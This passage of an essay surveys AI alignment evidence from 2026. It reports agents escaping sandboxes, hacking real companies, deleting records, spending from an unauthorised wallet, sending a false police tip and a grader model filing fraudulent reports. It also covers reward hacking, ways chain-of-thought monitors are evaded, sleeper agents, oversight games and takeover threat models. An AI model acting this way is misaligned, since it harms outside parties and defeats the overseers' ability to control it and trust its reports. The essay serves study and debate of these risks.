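Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, also from April, reports a more ordinary problem. On difficult work whose quality is hard to check, models are often sloppy and then oversell the result. The essay acknowledges that it draws on unusually difficult tasks, where these faults are more frequent and easier to see. They are still alignment failures in the plain sense, because no user wants poor work described as excellent, but an audit built around blackmail and murder would not count them.

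### What the models did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tests with reduced safeguards on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mink notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that the agents refused to deceive people into giving them access but continued other unauthorised activity, and that the relevant monitors were not running.

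OpenAI then set up a public page for cases of misbehaviour, and by mid-October it listed 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June. In one of the cases OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first refused it access. In another case, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task.

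Both models wrote down doubts before they acted. The first wrote several times about whether its actions were ethical, but continued. The second questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the wallet's details were public and its funds "effectively abandoned". Both had learned the relevant moral ideas from human writing, as expected under the argument from human text, but they used that knowledge partly to make excuses.

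Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, all during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic describes what followed:

- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public collection of code, from which 15 outside systems installed it, and then got into a security company's database.
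- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its practice target out of reach and tried to give up. The command for giving up did not work. After several more attempts to quit, it broke into a stranger's machine.

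In October Anthropic reported further, less destructive cases on real websites. In Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company explains that it had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July, on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model sent the police an invented tip. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In other cases Claude exploited flaws in outside servers or got round restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The police objected to hearing of the tip two months late.

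Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which grades such events by how far the agent overreached and deceived, warns that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much worse ones. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe as its four, which is reassuring. But only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed even surface signs of internet access, and if a model had no way to reach the outside world, its transcript can't show whether it would have done so.

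### Bad goals, persistence or poor containment

Poor containment explains how Anthropic's models reached real victims. If the connection had been closed, as everyone intended, the same behaviour would have harmed only imaginary companies. But poor containment does not explain why the models attacked, and it explains the other cases poorly. OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed environment. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model also took a series of unauthorised actions there.

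To find out why its models had acted as they did, Anthropic changed what the models could see at some point in the transcripts and reran them from there. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of unaltered reruns. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already accepted that. A notice forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had apparently assumed, without checking, that it was allowed to do this.

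Mythos 5 is more worrying. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. Stronger hints that the system was real barely changed its behaviour, and only unmistakable evidence stopped it. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same outputs without the preceding history, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Something about being in the middle of the task was distorting how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence. It was also more willing to admit possible harm after assurances that no outside observer would see its answer.

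Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal except finishing the exercise. The models did not hide their actions or work together. Anthropic attributes their behavior to recklessness and a bias toward interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The same explanation fits most of the OpenAI cases Forlini describes, though in one from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on its findings. Gemini's sabotage is still the clearest example of a model secretly working against its instructions for its own reasons, and it happened in a scenario that researchers had written to provoke it.

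Over-persistence is the best explanation of most of the record, but that is less comforting than it sounds. Carlsmith feared loss of control because power helps with almost any goal, including a harmless one. Mythos 5 showed this pattern on a small scale when it looked for money, tried to get a phone number and used other people's credentials just to complete an exercise.

Over-persistence may at least have a cause that developers can work on. Both companies suspect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, argues that OpenAI's scoring programs had probably rewarded undetected cheating, which made further cheating more likely. Anthropic tested the idea by training a Claude model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model attacked in 38% of runs,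 while none of the company's ordinary models attacked.

The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of recklessness, but not that it did so in Mythos 5, for which Anthropic found no single root cause. If bad rewards are an important cause, better rewards should help, and Anthropic has some evidence that extra training in accepting failure reduces the bias. But the company was already struggling to check its training tasks. When it stopped to review them in April 2026, it flagged over 10% for faults, and its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic also expects reward hacking to get harder to reduce as models advance.

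### What a good score is worth

An audit score measures how often a judge finds fault with a model in the situations researchers thought to stage. In June 2026, Anthropic's tests placed Mythos 5 about level with Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of every other earlier Claude. After the incidents, the company built a scenario like the one that had gone wrong, with no permitted way to succeed. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning. It had never staged an exercise with no legitimate solution and conflicting signs of whether the situation was real or simulated. The June score may have been a fair average over the scenarios it covered, but the model could still behave very badly in a situation the tests left out.

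The 82% also needs careful interpretation, because the auditor was trying to provoke harm and nobody knows how often such situations come up in ordinary use. In every run with severe harm, Mythos 5 had also written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Recognising this seems to have made it behave worse, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. The score would therefore be too harsh if the model could reliably tell tests from reality, but the summer's events showed that it could not.

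The judge can also be wrong. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reads transcripts for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. An auditing judge that reads similar reasoning could make the same mistake.

Newer models do better on the new tests. Claude Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs of the same scenario, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. In tasks that tempted them to leave a closed test environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had left it less certain.

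OpenAI reports a similar gain for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. It says that in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that over more than 54,000 simulated versions of tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The second result is more informative because those tasks resemble real work and nobody chose them to match one known failure. Mythos 5 also scored zero on Anthropic's own version of the Hugging Face attack, but that was little help in predicting what it would do in a slightly different exercise.

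Critics doubt that Astra's gains are as large as they appear. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that OpenAI does not report how often Sol behaved well in the runs where it was reasoning about the test itself, which makes the two models hard to compare. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when told to. Some of the drop in flagged misbehaviour could therefore be because the misbehaviour is harder to spot, though Astra also did better in OpenAI's tests of its actions.

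Together, the results support Leike on one important point. Once developers have identified a bad behaviour, they can usually make it much rarer within a model generation or two with fairly simple training. They are much worse at identifying such behaviour before it does harm outside the laboratory, and the argument from repeated correction depends on developers noticing it promptly. Forlini reports that OpenAI learned of the wallet incident in September, more than two months after it happened and the same month OpenAI released Sol's successor.

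## Whether success with present models carries over to superhuman ones

When OpenAI's staff investigated the wallet incident, they could see what the model had done and why it was wrong. Developers need to be able to judge a model's work this way to test and train it. A superintelligence would often do work that nobody could judge this way.

### When nobody can judge the work

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but explains why he is still very worried. He adapted the essay from a document he wrote for colleagues there. Developers have ground truth, a reliable verdict to train and test against, when a person can read a transcript and tell whether the model misbehaved. If the model is smarter than the person, its work may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to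 catch.

Suppose a model designs security software for a power grid, and no engineer can follow the design. People rating the design can see only that it passes their tests. A sound design and one with a backdoor would get the same score, so training would not favour the sound one. If the design with the backdoor ran slightly faster, training would favour it. The developer's safety tests would also fail to tell the two apart. Formal proofs avoid this problem, but they are available for very little of what people want from AI.

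Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares people supervising superhuman AI to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because they train the models they supervise, though they can train them only on what they can score.

In November 2025 Hubinger thought that developers had not yet reached this point. They sometimes needed AI to help them read transcripts, but only because the transcripts were so long. People could still understand most of the misbehaviour of 2026 too. Field retells a case from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site and met resistance from the project's maintainer. The agent invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email. This behaviour is alarming, but people could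 reconstruct it afterwards and see that it was wrong without superhuman insight.

### Pachocki on why training may not generalise

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, is less sure that researchers still understand what they are building. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, he describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them, and finds the results harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

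Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal people set it, which includes following instructions in the right order of priority and working out what people want. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably on them when its objectives are unclear or conflicting, or its situation is unfamiliar or hostile. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to finish an exercise may have a high degree of goal alignment. Pachocki admits the boundary is blurry, because an AI that really cared about a goal would try to infer the values behind it. When he talks about the long-term importance of alignment, he means value alignment.

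He calls generalisation "the fundamental challenge". A model learns its values in one set of situations and has to apply them in others. Smarter models work with more abstract ideas, in settings less like their training. The world is also changing, and a model trained today has to cope with many other AIs, for instance. It also has to keep its values whether or not it believes someone is supervising it, which is the hardest case to test because a test is a form of supervision.

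Developers mainly use two kinds of training to instil values, and Pachocki finds a weakness in each. One rewards good behaviour during reinforcement learning. While a model practises tasks, another AI usually checks its actions against a written specification or constitution, and training rewards the model for complying. This works very well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered and how well the model generalises to others. In his example, the Hugging Face attack, the agents refused to manipulate people but did not extend that restraint to other limits.

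The other approach draws on what a model has already learned from human writing. Developers train it on texts that encourage good conduct, or steer it toward the decent characters among the many it can imitate. Further training can undermine this. If developers push a model with generally good thoughts hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning and reinterpret those thoughts to permit whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents with another company's model. He doesn't name the model, but his description fits Mythos 5's insistence that it was in a simulation.

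The second weakness, that training on very difficult objectives weakens a model's good values, is more serious for superintelligence. Developers can add situations to the training set when they find a gap, but nobody knows how to make a system superhuman without much more training on such objectives. Pachocki reports real progress, but warns that progress in alignment that generalises may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence.

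### Reading the model's reasoning

Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and Pachocki doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks that, for now, checking whether alignment has worked is arguably even more important than the training methods. OpenAI has bet mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

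Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on developers rewarding the model only for the outcome of that reasoning. The model then gains nothing in training from making its written thoughts look innocent, so if it plans something bad, the plan may well appear there. If developers punished bad thoughts, they might teach the model to stop writing them down. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, partly to stop competitors from copying it but mainly to avoid pressure to tidy it up.

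Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", and he gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so some of the pressure they wanted to keep away from the reasoning gets in.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
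- Models have become much more capable without writing any reasoning at all. A model that can work out a plan in its head need not leave a record of it.

Better research practice might fix the first of these. The third is harder, because it comes from the general improvement every developer is trying to achieve. How much it matters depends on how much thought a particular kind of misbehaviour takes. Hubinger points out that a model could spoil an experiment by reversing a plus or minus sign, which takes hardly any thought. Another researcher replied that if people cross-checked the work and set traps for saboteurs, the model would have to think carefully about how to avoid being caught, and that thinking would be more likely to show. Both could be right, in which case the method's value depends on how closely people check everything else.

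Pachocki does not regard these problems as insurmountable. He hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity. Hubinger also places much of his hope in such monitors. A more capable model can be better at acting aligned in a test, but it isn't clear that it can be better at not *thinking* about the test while it does so. Hubinger concedes that more advanced models may think in concepts too alien for researchers to decode. Detecting a fault also doesn't fix it, and if developers train a model until the detector no longer flags a fault, the model may have learned only to evade the detector.

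### What present models have not tested

Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment might be about as hard as inventing the steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, a major open problem in computer science. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, Hubinger places the problem near the steam engine and expects them to succeed. But he argues that this kind of success has done little to rule out that alignment is as hard as Apollo.

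Early in 2024 he listed three ways a model might learn the wrong motives, and estimated how likely each was to be catastrophic. One was that learning to predict text might by itself produce a scheming agent, and he gave this 5–10%. He has since cut the estimate to 1–5%, because models that only predict text have kept behaving like predictors even as developers made them much larger.

Reinforcement learning might also bring out a bad persona that the model had picked up from human writing (10–15%). This has happened, but only in what Hubinger considers the easy version. The bad personas revealed their intentions in writing and were fooled by invented scenarios. They also acted like villainous AIs in films, for example by resorting to blackmail. Hubinger expects a more capable model to draw less on film villains and more on its own estimate of how a real superintelligence would act. A malign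 persona of that kind could be much better at hiding.

Long tasks in the real world worried him most (20–25%). Suppose a developer trains a model to run a business profitably for years. Money, influence and staying in operation all help with this, so training rewards the model for seeking them. With enough of this training, the model may become a consistent agent with long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well during training, since misbehaving would lead the developers to change its goals. Its good behaviour would earn full reward whatever its goals were, so training would no longer correct them.

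When Hubinger wrote, developers had done little training of this kind. The incidents of 2026 are relevant to the argument but do not settle it. Mythos 5's search for money and credentials fits his prediction, but it served only a single exercise and the model did not hide it. Nobody has found a released model with a secret long-term goal. This could be because no such model exists or because one is hiding its goal well, though the clumsiness of the known cases makes the second explanation unlikely for now.

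### The argument that there is only one chance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, considers the question less open. Its *The Problem* (2024) argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build one with anything like present methods.

Hubinger had suggested that if someone could work out what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection, he might well prefer that to what an average person would want. A critic in the discussion under his essay thought that Anthropic had come "not more than one millionth" of the way there. The critic expected wrong goals because they saw Claude as an actor playing a kind character, and thought any preferences the actor had would lead to different outcomes from human ones if it had vastly more options.

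Nobody can measure such a distance, and Hubinger's optimism about Claude 3 Opus and his critic's figure of one millionth are both personal judgements. The claim that strange preferences would lead to extinction also needs more support than it usually gets. A safe AI has to turn down opportunities to seize power, and an AI with strange preferences might do that reliably without wanting everything people want.

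The possibility that success with present models will carry over to superhuman ones is not very reassuring if the first failure cannot be corrected. While an AI is too weak to overpower people, developers can study and fix mistakes in its training. Above some level of ability, the same mistake could leave them unable to fix anything, and all their experience comes from below that level. The AI could also notice that it was able to take over for the first time. Even a long record of good behaviour would not show what it would do then, and no one could safely find out by giving it a real opportunity. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental problem in controlling what AIs want. Nate Soares of MIRI expects the transition itself to break many of the properties that had kept a system safe, because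 its abilities would generalise well at that point but its alignment would not.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable, objecting in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it treats "a vague conceptual argument" as a proof. But he accepts a more moderate version. In his view, models develop many kinds of strange behaviour, and they are becoming more coherent so that they can finish longer tasks. Some of the strange behaviour will therefore persist, and some of that will be destructive, at first to individuals and perhaps eventually, as models grow more capable, to humanity. He adds that a fault could arise in training and not appear in tests or small-scale use, because models behave differently in different circumstances. So although Amodei thinks the odds of avoiding disaster are good, he doubts that a clean safety record below human level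 is reliable evidence of safety above it.

The one-chance argument would be weaker if the dangerous level were far off and developers could approach it slowly. Paul Christiano doubts that they will. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, founded the Alignment Research Center, and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. On 9 November, in the first of three lectures in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as explaining that AI systems would control Earth as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

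In an interview with Patel (2026), Paul Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path, and put the risk of takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He expects better grading and fewer opportunities for reward hacking to help with the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

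These figures are one man's judgement and are not based on measurement. They still carry some weight, because he helped to create the standard training method and has no obvious motive to belittle it. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) also reports that when he joined OpenAI's board, he was already saying that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a later lecture in which he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" within a few months. Several generations of models might fit into those months, but people would have little time to learn from each.

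Other specialists disagree strongly. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky told a conference in August that neither current institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence. His opponent was Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute and now chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. Irving raised his hand high to signal that he strongly disagreed.

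### Measuring oversight across a gap in ability

If people cannot judge a superintelligence on their own, they might be able to with the help of other AIs. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well this could work. They treated oversight as a contest between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a Houdini that tries to defeat it. Language models played both roles in four games.

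| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from extra ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help to find a secret killer through discussion and votes | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right after three rounds | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its ordinary tests | Houdini | 10.0% |
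| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company over five simulated months | Guard | 9.4% |

The researchers scored the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If Houdini leads by *d* points in a game, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), so a lead of 400 gives the Guard about one chance in eleven. They measured general ability with a separate Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted a line for each game showing how skill in each role rises with general ability, allowing for a floor below which a model can't play at all and a ceiling above which more intelligence doesn't help.

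The success rates are for a chain of oversight. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of an even stronger model. Adding steps makes each one smaller and easier, but every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game, but even with that number, the overseers mostly lost at a gap of 400 points in general ability. Debate looks much better than the other games only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The rates generally fall further as the gap widens, with Debate levelling off near 50%.

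These numbers are not forecasts, because the models were role-playing on instruction, a language model narrates Wargames and decides its outcome, and the researchers assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. The figure for Backdoor Code also seems inconsistent with the game results, in which even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards. The slopes may be more useful than the percentages. In three of the four games, extra ability helped the Guard more than it helped Houdini, which suggests that developers could choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer. The exception was detecting malicious code, where extra ability helped Houdini more. This is a concern because AI agents spend much of their time writing code.

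Engels and colleagues also show how a modest risk builds up. If each round of oversight has a 10% chance of permanent failure, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven rounds.

An older experiment, from 2022, seems more hopeful. Bowman and colleagues gave people without specialist knowledge an unreliable language model to consult, and the people answered difficult questions better than either they or the model could alone. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the people it helps and that of the experts who know the answers. But a researcher who later repeated part of the experiment wrote in a comment on Hubinger's essay that it probably worked because people and models knew different things. Some participants seem to have relied on the model only when they were unsure, and those who talked with it for longer were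 less likely to be right. On questions about a story, participants did well because people were better readers than the language models of 2022. They would not have that advantage over a system that was better at everything.

### The case that each generation can check the next

Garriga-Alonso, who gave up his safety job after concluding that alignment was going well, replied to Hubinger. He thinks overseers never have to supervise a model much more capable than they are, because developers who have one aligned model can use it to align the next, slightly smarter one. The new model is less capable than the old one for most of its training, so the old model can help establish good values early, while it is still the more capable of the two. He compares the process to mathematical induction, with Claude 3 Opus as the first case.

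Mathematical induction works because the step never fails, but each step in Garriga-Alonso's plan would carry some risk, as in the chains that Engels and colleagues modelled. He can fairly reply that their calculation treats every failure as final, whereas developers have noticed and repaired many failures so far. His plan needs failed steps to be either very rare or noticed in time to repair.

Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope and gives it a reasonable chance, but doubts that bad steps would stay visible. A misaligned model too weak to take over the world could still do lasting harm when companies use it to help design its successor. It could quietly align the successor to itself and leave the takeover to a later generation. People would then have lost their chance to correct the problem some time before anything dramatic happened. At the time, Anthropic still relied extensively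 on direct human review to catch alignment problems, so the handover from one generation to the next was mostly a plan.

They also disagree about whether the steps will stay small. Hubinger argues that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between successive models widens, citing the length of tasks AI can complete and the revenue it earns. Another participant, who had worked on an index of AI capabilities, answered that the same progress looks linear on other scales. Scores on Chatbot Arena and on that index had been rising steadily, and the gaps had not been growing. Chess shows the same pattern. Each decade, computers became 100 to 1,000 times faster, while the ratings of chess programs rose by roughly 400 points.

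The Elo scale seems the better choice for oversight because it measures how often one model beats another, so the evidence from 2025 favors Garriga-Alonso on this point. But the participant who defended the straight line also expects it to bend upward in the period that matters, once AI takes over much of the research.

Optimists can also point to the record of past predictions. Early theorists imagined an AI that would pass through the human range of ability in minutes and ruthlessly pursue a single goal. Present models have spent years in that range and behave more like a collection of human characters. Amodei similarly says that his company's research does not bear out the assumption that an AI must have one narrow goal. This record should lower confidence in the old theory and in forecasts of near-certain doom that rest on it. It is weaker evidence that a superhuman system would be safe.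 Hubinger, for example, predicted in early 2023 that models trained only to predict text would be fairly benign, and he bases his present worry on a kind of training that had barely begun at the time.

Both sides expect new models to keep behaving well, so more good behaviour won't settle the argument. They disagree about whether a model that seems aligned could do deliberate harm without any sign of it in its written reasoning or internal activity. Garriga-Alonso lists such hidden harm among the discoveries that would count against his view, along with values that drift from one generation to the next and jumps in ability that keep getting larger.

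To test for this, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. One team could secretly train a hidden goal into a strong model, preferably through the long, realistic tasks that worry Hubinger. A second team, helped only by weaker models, would then try to find the goal while working on tasks that its members cannot judge themselves. If the second team nearly always succeeds with helpers one generation behind, and keeps succeeding as both models improve, that supports Garriga-Alonso's induction. If it succeeds less often as the tasks become harder for its members to judge, Hubinger is right that the easy part came first.

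The few results of this kind favour the optimists. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour, and simple detectors that read a network's internal activity were very good at catching them. But the researchers had deliberately added the deception, and people could still understand the models. A goal that a model acquires by accident during training may be harder to find.

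## Having AI do the alignment research in time

Most AI companies' main alignment strategy is to have AI speed up safety research, so that safety methods improve along with the models, according to frmsaul's *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026). Researchers call this automated alignment research. The companies hope it will mean that people never have to search a superintelligence for hidden goals without AI help. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane describes OpenAI's aim as "using each generation of AI to help make the next one safer".

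In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues for having AI do the alignment research. He accepts that aligning a superintelligence may be extremely difficult, but says people only have to build a model that is about as good at alignment research as they are, and aligned well enough that they would trust it with the work more than they trust themselves. They could still follow the model's work, since alignment research is their own field. And if human researchers can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model of the same ability can too.

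If the alignment problem is beyond the best human researchers however long they work, an AI of equal ability will not solve it directly either, though it might help build a more capable AI that could.

### What has to go right

The plan has five steps:

1. Developers build a model that does alignment research about as well as the best people. It has to manage every part of the work that matters, including the choice of what to study.
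2. They establish that it is trustworthy. In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike separated training methods, which make a model more aligned, from validation methods, which measure how aligned it is. A developer who trains a model on the validation tests learns only that it can pass them.
3. They run many copies of it and check the results. Someone must be able to tell sound research from research that merely looks sound. Leike expected this to be feasible because checking is often easier than doing. If an AI assistant points out a bug in a program, for instance, a person can confirm it far more easily than they could have found it.
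4. The copies align a more capable successor, which then takes over the research. Sound alignment has to survive every handover, even as people understand less and less of the work.
5. All of this happens before anyone builds a superintelligence that nobody has aligned.

### How near such a researcher is

Leike thought in January 2026 that an AI researcher of this kind was in sight. At the start of 2025, people at Anthropic still wrote most of their research code by hand. By the end of the year, Claude wrote almost all of it, ran tests and other standard procedures mostly by itself, and did most of the transcript reading. Claude models from Sonnet 3.7 onward had also passed the brainstorming interview that his team uses to assess researchers. He expects the remaining progress to come through many small improvements, which would let developers adjust their safeguards as they go.

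He also mentions an informal poll from around November 2025, in which alignment managers were willing to lose 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the managers thought AI was raising each person's output by roughly 11–33%. That gain is useful but far short of AI doing the research itself, though the models have improved a great deal since the poll.

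In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a small version of the plan. They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in another model, such as deception and flattery, one fault at a time. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the benchmark scores to improve the method. The best methods significantly reduced the faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in simulated audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse than the best of the agents. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not help.

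Eight hours is not long for a research problem, and the comparison uses the agents' best methods, so it may somewhat overstate their ability. Still, safety teams do this kind of work all the time, and the AI was better at it. The larger limitation is that every one of these faults already had a public benchmark, while nobody had a test for the fault that led Mythos 5 to attack real computers. The agents automated a part of alignment that developers were already fairly good at, which is removing a fault once they have identified it.

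Work without clear right answers has gone less well. Leike calls such work "hard fuzzy tasks" and counts alignment research among them. He admits that his team made little progress on these tasks despite devoting much of its scalable oversight research to them in 2025. He isn't sure why, but his best guess is that thinking for longer doesn't help a model much on the fuzzy tasks for which researchers do have reliable answers, so methods that rely on such thinking have little to improve.

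Leike suggests several ways around this. Much alignment research already produces a score, such as the results of automated audits, and researchers could write detailed marking schemes for other areas. Models with poor taste in research questions could try many of them and have someone filter the findings. Developers could also train taste directly on examples. Leike adds that his team spends very little time on decisions that depend on taste.

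But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to how much depends on it. Researchers might choose the wrong measure of safety in an afternoon and waste a year as a result. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates experiments from conceptual work, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He expects AI to take over the experiments fairly soon, but he counts benchmark design as conceptual work and notes that it is often the hardest part of an experimental project. Some evidence suggests that models are weak at this kind of work. When METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Better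 models have come out since June, and the weakness may not be permanent.

### Ten generations in a row

The arithmetic that Engels and colleagues used for chains of oversight also applies to this plan. If each generation passes on sound alignment with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins every later generation, the chance that *n* generations all succeed is *p*^*n*. For ten generations, that chance is about 0.60 if *p* is 0.95 and about 0.82 if *p* is 0.98. A developer who wants a 0.90 chance of success over ten generations needs *p* to be about 0.99.

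Nobody has measured *p* or knows how many generations there would be. But a research team that succeeded 95% of the time would be doing extremely well, and over ten generations it would still have about a 40% chance of failing at least once.

The generations are unlikely to be independent, because developers would probably use much the same methods, data and tests for all of them. This could raise the chance that the whole chain is sound. For example, if one method has a 95% chance of working for every generation and otherwise fails at the first, each generation still has a 95% chance of being sound, but the whole chain does too, rather than the 60% chance it would have if the generations were independent.

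The risk of failure may also change from one handover to the next. If each generation is more capable and therefore harder to check, the early handovers will be the easiest. If the first has a 1% risk of failure, the second 2%, and so on up to 10% for the tenth, the probability that all ten succeed is about 0.57. On the other hand, each generation might be better at alignment research than the last. If the risk starts at 5% and halves each time, the probability that all ten succeed is about 0.90. Whether the plan is promising therefore depends a lot on whether the difficulty of aligning the next model grows faster than the current model's skill at aligning it.

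Catching mistakes would change the result more than almost anything else. Suppose 5% of attempts fail, a test catches 80% of the failures and never rejects a sound model, and the developer trains a replacement whenever a model fails the test. Out of 100 attempts, 95 produce sound models and one produces an unsound model that passes. A model that passes therefore has a 95/96 (about 0.99) probability of being sound, and the probability that ten generations are all sound is about 0.90. If the test catches only half the failures, that probability falls to about 0.77.

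These figures assume that the developer hasn't trained the models to pass the test, and that the test works as well on the tenth generation as on the first. They also assume that the tester is honest, but a model that was secretly aligning its successor to itself, as Hubinger fears, would be unlikely to report the failure.

### When the reviewers are all copies

AI would do much of the testing, quite possibly using copies or close relatives of the model that did the research. A reader commenting on Leike's essay argues that this would remove what makes human science reliable. Individual scientists don't have especially good judgement, but groups working independently make different mistakes and criticise one another, so errors tend to come out eventually. If one model does nearly all the research in a field, the whole field shares its mistakes.

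If five reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time and their errors are independent, all five miss it with a probability of 0.3^5, or about one in 400. If they are copies that always miss the same things, the probability stays at 30% however many copies are added. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since the same model often gives different answers on different attempts.

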